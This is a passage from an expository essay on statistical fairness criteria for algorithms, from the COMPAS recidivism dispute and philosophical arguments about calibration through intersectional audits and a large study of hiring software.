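A fifth criterion, calibration within groups, applies to the scores rather than the flags. If a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of reoffending, then 70 percent of the people with that score should reoffend in each group, and the same should hold for every other score. A weaker version requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group, which suits a scale like COMPAS's that doesn't express probabilities.

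Calibration and predictive parity sound similar, but a system can have one without the other. Suppose software flags everyone with a score above 0.5. Everyone it flags has a score of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another. If the scores are calibrated, 90 percent of the flags are right in the first group and 60 percent in the second, so the software fails predictive parity.

Few people defend equal selection rates as a fairness criterion for predicting reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the criterion hard to motivate for this purpose, though it may suit hiring or admissions. Even perfect predictions of arrest would fail it if arrest rates differed between groups.

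### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the two error rates in the table. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, and researchers led by Anthony Flores found that the scores were calibrated by race. Neither reply showed that ProPublica had miscalculated the error rates.

The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the disparity. Some critics thought that a medium score should not count as a flag, but Chouldechova found large gaps at a higher cut-off too. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive one wrongly.

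A mistake in the data affects Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset contained too many reoffenders, and correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The correction changes Northpointe's predictive values because they depend on the proportion of people who reoffended. It barely changes ProPublica's error rates because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who didn't.

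COMPAS also treated women and men differently, though this received less attention. Among defendants it rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years. COMPAS therefore failed a test for sex that was very similar to the one its defenders said it passed for race. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why the criteria conflict

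COMPAS's makers could not have satisfied everyone by adjusting the software. Chouldechova showed why with an equation relating a group's error rates, predictive value and base rate, the share of the group that actually has the outcome.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the software correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) people. If the predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

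FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend and the software flags 350 of them. Those 350 make up 70 percent of all flags, so the software also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 0.3, the software flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 13 percent.

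A designer can choose which figure will differ. In each cell below, the group with the base rate of 0.5 comes first.

| What the designer equalises | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negatives | 30% and 13% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% |
| PPV and false positives | 13% and 13% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 70% |
| Both error rates | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 50% |

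The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Calibration generally conflicts with having the same average score in each group among people who reoffend and among people who don't. Even approximate equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

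Base rates in ProPublica's data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones, so COMPAS had to have some imbalance, but not this much. The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants, so with equal predictive values and false negative rates, their false positive rate would have been 1.63 times the white rate. It was 1.91 times as high because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72 percent) than of white ones (52 percent). The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this.

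Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much imbalance has to remain when scores are accurate on average across the whole population. A weighted sum of the calibration gaps and the gaps in average scores among people with the same outcome equals the software's average squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of the people who don't.

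In the example above, with 1,000 people in each group, the group with the higher base rate makes up 500 of the 800 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,200 others, so its shares of the two differ by 0.21. If the average squared error is 0.20, the gaps have to add up to 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.042. Halving the error halves that total. Improving accuracy therefore reduces the conflict, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of gap for another. Individual gaps can still be large when the total is small, because a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other.

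### Hedden's argument from coins and rooms

If fairness required all these criteria, almost every predictive system would be unfair. Some philosophers conclude that fairness doesn't require all of them. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates are the wrong measure. Brian Hedden considers eleven criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) and rejects all but calibration within groups.

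Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin at random and then goes, also at random, to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A predictor has to say whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It will sometimes be wrong, because coin flips involve chance, but no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden's argument has three premises:

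1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. It can violate every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness doesn't require any of the other ten. To establish the third premise, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

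| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The differences arise because Room B has more coins with a bias close to 0.5, which are harder to predict. Base rates can't be the cause, since they are equal across the rooms. The example counts against both Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's charge, because predictive parity fails along with equality of error rates. Calibration must hold here, since every score is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

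Nobody acts on the predictions in the example, so someone might object that nothing in it could be unfair. Hedden answers that even if prizes and penalties depended on the predictions, the predictor would still not treat anyone differently because of their room.

Hedden argues for keeping calibration because without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. Calibration isn't enough for fairness, and Hedden doesn't claim that it is. Software that gave every member of a group that group's base rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated within each group, even though it ignored everything else about each person.

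### Whether rooms can stand in for races

Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. But he argues that these differences don't matter, because one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

That is true of a criterion meant to apply to any two groups, but a defender of equal error rates can make the narrower claim that fairness requires similar error rates between groups where injustice has put one at a disadvantage. The coin example doesn't refute this claim, just as a healthy person who ignores their sugar intake doesn't refute a doctor who says that people with diabetes must watch theirs.

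Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take this approach in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, arguing that a model is unjust if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because camera makers have treated lighter skin as normal. In Hedden's case, by contrast, the difference between the rooms is entirely a statistical accident, with no injustice behind it. Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach make a similar argument.

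Hedden also offers a version with real behaviour, such as defaulting on loans, in which injustice may have affected people's characteristics before they enter the rooms. But people are still assigned to rooms at random, so the injustice is unrelated to the groups being compared, and this version doesn't answer Lazar and Stone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gray Grant objects that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan may have trouble proving it, because lenders see little besides their poor neighbourhood. This problem doesn't arise in Hedden's example, because every coin has a complete and accurate label.

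Suppose instead that the labels in room B have worn off. The only information left for the predictor is that the coins there average a 0.5 chance of heads, so it gives everyone in room B that score. A person in room B whose coin has a 0.9 chance of heads now gets a much less accurate score than someone in room A with an identical coin, and could reasonably complain. Because the scores in room B are still calibrated, a calibration test would miss this disparity, but a comparison of errors would reveal it.

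In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises another reply, written with Eleonora Viganò and colleagues. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from data about other people. Hedden's second version avoids this difference only by assuming that each score equals the person's true probability, an assumption no lender or court can check.

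These replies limit the argument, but they don't establish that error rates must be equal across races. COMPAS, for example, does not clearly violate Lazar and Stone's condition. Its predictions were right for 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white ones, and ProPublica's figures don't show whether Northpointe could have narrowed that small gap. The gap in false positive rates was much larger, but part of it follows from the difference in base rates. Whether that part is fair depends on why the base rates differ, which the example of the rooms doesn't address.

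### Hu's objection to calibration

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration does not guarantee that a score will "mean the same thing" whoever receives it, because everyone belongs to many groups. Calibration is popular partly because it seems to offer this guarantee. Hu's example is software that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

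| How an official might classify Emily | Share of people in that class with a score of 8 who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and 20 years old | 70% |

The software is calibrated by race and by age, since Black people and 35-year-olds with a score of 8 also have the outcome 80 percent of the time. It is not calibrated by sex, because the figure for men with that score is 92.5 percent. So Emily's score means the same as a Black man's if the official classifies them by race, but something different if the official classifies them by sex. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which class gives that person's probability.

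Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because for any other predictor someone could define a group consisting of the people it got wrong. Hu adds that finding the right class for each person would make calibration unnecessary, because an official could look up that class's rate and ignore the score.

A defender might say that calibration is a claim only about groups, namely that women's scores, taken together, mean the same as men's. Hu answers that software scores individuals, and that a group average doesn't help someone whose own score is misleading. Hedden makes a claim about individuals as members of groups, which is that calibration protects them from being treated unfairly because of the group they belong to. Hu replies that a statistic can't show this either. Emily may be a woman with a wrong score, but that doesn't show that her score is wrong because she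 is a woman.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, offer a partial technical answer. Suppose two models that seem equally good disagree about 1,000 people, giving them average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If 620 have the outcome, the first model was wrong about this set of people, and its designers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert argue that two models can't remain equally well supported while making very different predictions about a large share of the population. They accept that this doesn't determine any one individual's probability. Hu similarly says that methods that calibrate scores for many groups at once may improve accuracy but don't ensure that two people's scores mean the same thing.

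Hu's objection therefore refutes the promise to individuals, but auditors can still use calibration. The finding that COMPAS's high scores overstated women's risk relative to men's is useful whatever Emily's true probability may be. Because of the objection, however, an auditor can't report that scores are "calibrated" without saying for which groups. A judge who relied on calibration by race could still have misread the score of every woman in Broward County.

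Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration on different grounds, arguing in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring. If that is right, defenders of calibration have to explain why software should be judged differently.

### A failed criterion as evidence

Deborah Hellman thinks that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives can suggest unfairness but is not itself unfair. Anyone who sets a cut-off has to decide how much worse it is to jail someone harmless than to release someone dangerous, and fairness requires making that judgment in the same way for Black and white defendants. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5, and 349 and 461 for white defendants, a ratio of 0.8. This difference suggests that someone cared less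 about jailing harmless Black people than harmless white people.

But the ratio of false positives to false negatives also depends on the base rate. Suppose that in both groups, a test wrongly flags 30 percent of people who would not reoffend and misses 30 percent of those who would. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, it makes 150 errors of each kind, so the ratio is 1. With a base rate of 0.3, it makes 210 false positives and 90 false negatives, so the ratio is 2.3. The ratios differ even though nobody has valued the two groups differently, which is why Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion and not as proof.

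Hedden can accept this view, since the coin argument concerns only what fairness requires. The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence is, which depends on what else could explain the gap. ProPublica applied the same cut-off to everyone, so a harsher cut-off for Black defendants can't explain COMPAS's ratios. An auditor would have to look at the base rates, the distribution of scores, and the questions Northpointe based the scores on.

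The evidence also depends on what officials do with a prediction. A false positive harms a defendant if the judge responds with jail, but may help if the judge offers a place in a job-training programme. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of software are only vaguely related to what happens to people, and that critics should examine the institutions using it. This is a good reason to look beyond error rates but a weaker reason to ignore them, because someone investigating a court would want to know, among other things, how many harmless people were flagged.

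### Matched pairs

Auditors can rule out innocent explanations for a disparity by comparing people who are alike in other respects. ProPublica adjusted statistically for age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Fabian Beigang proposes applying the fairness criteria to matched groups. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply to a bank for loans, and 600 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white applicants have low incomes. In both races, 40 percent of low-income applicants and 10 percent of high-income applicants would default. The bank flags every low-income applicant as a bad risk.

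An auditor matches each Black applicant with one white applicant of the same income level until no more pairs are possible. This produces 200 low-income pairs and 400 high-income pairs.

| | Black, all | White, all | Black, matched | White, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay but have a flag | 50% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Would default but have no flag | 14% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Would default, among those with a flag | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

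The bank satisfies predictive parity among all applicants, but its error rates are very unequal. When only matched applicants are compared, it satisfies every criterion in the table. Matching equalises the base rates, which removes the cause of the conflict between the criteria. The main appeal of Beigang's proposal is that an auditor no longer has to choose between the two sides of the COMPAS dispute.

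A drawback of the matched comparison is that it omits 400 low-income Black applicants, all of whom the bank flagged, because no white applicants are left to pair with them. It also omits 400 high-income white applicants, none of whom the bank flagged. As with the mathematics degree in the screening test, omitting them assumes that income is separate from race, which is false under Hu's thick constructivism.

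Someone who rejects Hu's view can still find the matched result incomplete. It shows whether the bank treats Black and white applicants with the same income differently, but not whether the bank is justified in relying so heavily on income when the burden falls mainly on Black applicants. To judge that, the auditor needs the 400 people whom the matching left out.

### When the recorded outcome is an arrest

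Every criterion except equal selection rates compares predictions with later outcomes, so it depends on how those outcomes are recorded. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, in line with Northpointe's guide, so the base rates of 51 and 39 percent are rearrest rates. But police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they may arrest people who have done nothing. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study by Canadian researchers, who suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

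Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group commit new crimes. In each group, software flags 280 of those 400 and wrongly flags 120 of the other 600. The police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other, whether or not the software flagged them, and arrest nobody else.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, by crimes | 40% | 40% |
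| False positive rate, by crimes | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value, by crimes | 70% | 70% |
| Base rate, by arrests | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate, by arrests | 27% | 33% |
| Predictive value, by arrests | 53% | 35% |

The software treats the groups identically if the auditor measures crimes. If the auditor measures arrests, the software appears too harsh on the lightly policed group, because more of that group's offenders escape arrest and count as false positives. A developer who tried to correct this might raise the scores of the heavily policed group. The scores would then predict arrests better and crimes worse, and the change would harm the group that police already watched most closely.

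Chouldechova's equation still holds, but it applies to whatever outcome is in the data. Software with predictive parity for arrests must therefore have unequal error rates for arrests. The equation doesn't show that Black and white defendants committed crimes at different rates, and it can't be used to calculate COMPAS's error rates for unrecorded crimes.

People with very different views of race can agree on this, because it requires only that an arrest is not the same as a crime. A thick constructionist might go further and argue that if heavier police supervision is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, the arrest rate partly describes how police treat Black people. Using it as a fact about the defendants would then misplace the responsibility.

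*Making a Murderer* describes how risk scores can also change the outcomes they predict, because they can influence people's sentences, which can in turn influence whether those people commit further crimes. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged people would have reoffended if released. A judge instead jails all 100 for several months because of the flag, many lose their jobs, and 55 reoffend after their release. An auditor checking the records will count 55 correct predictions, including 15 that came true only because the judge acted on them. If judges jail more people in one group because of these flags, that group's base rate will rise, and the next version of the software will be trained on the higher rate.

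## Intersectional groups and pooled results

A hiring system can meet a fairness criterion for race and for sex separately while rejecting most Black women. It can also meet the criterion across a year's pooled decisions while failing it for every job it screened. An auditor therefore has to decide how finely to divide both the people and the decisions, and either choice can change whether the system passes.

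### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

Five Black women sued General Motors in the 1970s. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it cut jobs in a later recession, it dismissed its newest workers first, including every Black woman hired after 1970. The women argued that this seniority rule prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court in Missouri ruled that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women before 1964, though all of them were white. It suggested that the women pursue their race claim by joining another lawsuit against the company.

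The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used this case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) to introduce intersectionality, the idea that race, sex and other attributes can combine to produce disadvantages that examining each attribute alone would miss. Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from any direction, or several at once, can injure someone standing in the middle. Black women may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both together, or a kind directed only at Black women. The court's method could not detect the last kind because the court accepted the employer's treatment of white women as an answer to the charge of sexism. Other courts have been more receptive since that ruling. In 1980, a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats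 Black men and white women fairly.

Some philosophers think intersectionality also bears on what race and gender are. Sara Bernstein argues in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality* (2020) that being a Black woman is prior to being Black and being a woman, in the way a whole can be prior to its parts. Someone can instead think that a Black woman is simply a person who is both Black and a woman, and still accept Crenshaw's point about the lawsuit. On either view, comparing Black women with other workers would reveal the layoffs.

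Analysts may disagree about how to read a result. Suppose a test passes 60 percent of white men, 50 percent of white women, 50 percent of Black men and 40 percent of Black women. A statistician might report no intersectional effect, because a 10-point penalty for being Black and another for being a woman add up to the 20-point gap between white men and Black women. But the same figures could arise if the test rejected Black women for reasons that applied to nobody else, so the pass rates alone can't establish why Black women did worst.

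### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied this kind of comparison to three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
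| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The Face++ figures illustrate Crenshaw's point. Darker skin made no difference to the error rate for men, so an auditor who tested only men would have found no skin-tone disparity. Averaging over all women would have given an error rate of about 21 percent, which is too low for darker-skinned women and too high for lighter-skinned women.

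Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race because people of one race vary widely in appearance and because countries draw racial categories differently. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and grouped its six types into lighter and darker. Skin type is a suitable category for testing software that has only an image to work from, but using it doesn't establish that skin colour caused the errors. Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from different countries than the lighter-skinned ones, and their photographs could have differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African photographs separately and found the same pattern. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues later found that digitally changing only the skin tone in photographs had little effect, which suggests that other features of the faces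 mattered more.

Buolamwini and Gebru assigned binary gender labels based on names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance, and acknowledged that two categories don't cover everyone. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested similar products on photographs that people had tagged with their own gender. The products misclassified up to 38 percent of trans men as women, and misclassified every nonbinary person because they had no nonbinary label.

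The error rates in the table are out of date. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had higher rates of 31 percent and 22.5 percent. This difference is fairly good evidence that naming a company and a subgroup prompted repairs, though the companies might have improved their products anyway. Microsoft withdrew gender prediction from its public service in 2022.

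### Fairness gerrymandering

Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu showed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) how misleading results for single attributes can be. In an example based on theirs, 400 people apply for a job.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
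| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Every comparison by race alone or by sex alone gives a ratio of 1.00, yet Black women pass at less than half the rate of Black men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. A developer who adjusts software until it passes separate tests for race and sex may produce such a pattern by accident, since neither test detects it.

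Their remedy is to test a large collection of subgroups at once. If a subgroup *g* makes up a share α(*g*) of the applicants and has selection rate *r*(*g*), and the overall selection rate is *r*, the system passes when, for every subgroup in the collection:

α(*g*) × |*r*(*g*) − *r*| ≤ γ

γ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. Each subgroup in the table has a share of 0.25 and a rate that differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so its violation is 0.05. Checking every subgroup soon becomes impractical, so software searches for the worst one. Kearns and colleagues proved that in the worst case this search is as hard as a general learning problem that researchers had long regarded as intractable. However, approximate methods worked on the real datasets they tried.

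The formula multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population because small samples give unreliable rates, but this can let unfair treatment of a small group pass. In the earlier example, a recruiter accepted 490 of 1,000 applicants but none of the 20 who were nonbinary. The gap between the overall and nonbinary acceptance rates is 0.49, and the nonbinary share is 0.02. The violation is therefore 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098, and the recruiter passes if γ is 0.01. Auditors who use this formula should also report the unweighted gap for small groups, with its margin of error.

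### More groups and smaller samples

The Missouri court feared that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The table shows how groups become more numerous and smaller as an auditor adds attributes, assuming 1,000 applicants spread evenly across them. The last column shows roughly how far apart two groups' pass rates must be for the difference to be statistically significant when both rates are near 50 percent.

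| Attributes | Groups | Average group size | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (two groups) | 2 | 500 | 6 points |
| Sex and race (seven groups) | 14 | 71 | 16 points |
| Sex, race, age (five bands) and disability (yes or no) | 140 | 7 | 52 points |

With 140 groups, the audit can miss any disparity short of near-total exclusion, and it will also flag disparities that don't exist. Even if the system treated every group identically, tests at the usual 5 percent level would flag about seven of them. Statisticians can require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons, but that makes real disparities harder to find.

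Claimants in court face the same problem. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which the court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company. She then had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone, a much smaller sample.

When a group is small, auditors often use data from larger groups to help estimate its results. The estimate for Black women then moves towards the value predicted from the figures for Black people and for women. This reduces random error, but it assumes that Black women's treatment resembles the sum of a race effect and a gender effect, which scholars of intersectionality dispute. The technique is useful when the auditor also publishes the raw figures. Collecting more years of data is often better, if the system has not changed over that period.

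### Which subgroups matter, and who decides

No system that makes mistakes can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because someone could always define a group made up of the people it got wrong, as Lily Hu notes about calibration. An auditor therefore needs a reason to care about one group more than another. The auditor could use Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account of discrimination, in which a group matters if belonging to it affects how people treat one another across a wide range of social settings. Black women are such a group, unlike people born on a Tuesday.

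The condition may be too narrow for software. Sandra Wachter points out that algorithms can disadvantage groups that no society has singled out, such as dog owners or video gamers. A bank that refused dog owners for no good reason would treat them unfairly because the refusal was arbitrary, and a random set of customers refused in the same way would have an equally strong complaint. Women and racial minorities have an additional complaint, because they are likely to meet similar treatment from other banks, employers and landlords.

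Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that the number of subgroups seems endless only in the abstract. Crenshaw needed just four groups (Black and white women and men) to explain intersectionality. An auditor checking for illegal discrimination can start from the attributes the law protects, and one studying a particular workplace can ask who has reason to expect trouble there. Wang's advice keeps the number of groups manageable, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the audit's purpose. In practice this is often a legislator, the designer of a form, or a software vendor choosing the minimum size for a group. The judge in the General Motors case had the same power and used it to exclude Black women as a group.

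People who suspect a disparity could nominate groups before anyone looks at the results, which would limit both evasion and false alarms. A computer could then search for groups that nobody had thought of. Because a search through thousands of subgroups will find some that did badly by chance, the auditor should test any apparent disparities it finds on new data before reporting them.

### Pooling decisions across jobs

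Dividing decisions raises the same issue as dividing people. Suppose groups A and B apply for two jobs, and the same vendor's software screens the applicants for both.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job two | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio of 1.00 correctly describes the vendor's total output, but it does not help a member of group B who applied for job one. The two gaps also do not offset each other, because they affect different people and the jobs may differ in pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

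Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the screening software passes 60 percent of each group for job one and 20 percent of each for job two. If 150 members of group A apply for job one and 50 for job two, 100 of the 200 pass. If group B's application numbers are reversed, only 60 of its 200 pass. The pooled ratio is 0.60, although the ratio for each job is 1.00. The separate results show no disparity in the software's screening, but it is still worth asking why so few members of group B applied for the job with the higher pass rate. A recruiter may have steered them away from it.

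Splitting decisions too finely also hides disparities. If 12 of 20 white applicants and 8 of 20 Black applicants pass for one job, the gap could easily be chance. If the same gap appears in each of ten jobs, chance is a very poor explanation. An auditor can compare applicants within each job and then combine the ten gaps. This finds a disparity that consistently favors one group, but gaps in opposite directions still cancel out, so the auditor should also publish the separate results.

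### The 2026 hiring study

Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about how much pooling hides. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model, which never receives an applicant's name or race, gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "recommend", and Bommasani and colleagues treat anything lower as a rejection,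 since employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to consider those who aren't recommended.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, above the four-fifths guideline. Researchers from pymetrics had reported a similar result.

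Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

| | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the highest group's rate |
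|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian applicants | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic applicants | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White applicants | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. Some summaries, including Stanford HAI's, give the 26 percent as a share of Black applicants, but 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions.

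Even partial pooling hid the problem. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation type, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below four-fifths only in architecture and engineering. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that some models favoured a group that others disfavoured, roughly as in the warehouse and finance example. Pooling also averaged the positions with adverse impact together with the many that had none.

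Dividing applicants by race and gender together changed the figures again. Only 0.56 percent of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women, but 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35.4 percent. The disparities mostly followed race, and the software recommended similar shares of Black women (53 percent) and Black men (52 percent) overall, so these figures don't show that Black women faced a special penalty.

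Part of the rise from 25.9 percent may come from the method. The study compares each group with the one that had the highest pass rate, and the highest of eight rates tends to exceed the highest of four by chance alone. If every group has 30 applicants and a true pass rate of 50 percent, the highest observed rate will average about 59 percent among four groups and 63 percent among eight. A group that passes at exactly 50 percent then has a ratio of 0.84 with four groups and 0.79 with eight. The study's significance test screens out most of these chance disparities, but figures for four groups and for eight are still not directly comparable.

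About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not count those applicants and had to skip positions with too few answers, so they expect their totals to be too low. That is plausible, but the gap at any one position could be larger or smaller than it appears if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't. Many applicants were also outside the United States, so the US categories and threshold serve as a common standard for comparison, and crossing the threshold does not always have legal consequences.

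The study cannot show whether the games predict good work, whether a less discriminatory test was available, or whom the employers hired. Bana told Smith that the team had no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

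### One applicant, many rejections

Separate results for each position can also hide repeated rejections of the same person, because they don't link that person's applications. Among people who applied to four positions in the study, pymetrics rejected 10 percent from all four. If each application had an independent 41.8 percent chance of rejection, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3 percent. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and pymetrics rejected 4 percent of them, about 20 people, from all ten.

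Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers rely on the same or similar software. Employers that use pymetrics certainly share some data and models, since the company stores game results for 330 days and reuses them, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. But independent employers would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others. The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found no excess of repeated rejections there. But the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be similarly appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every firm to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants.

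The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but a person applying to a handful of similar jobs could still fail every time.

### Pooling by salary, age and year

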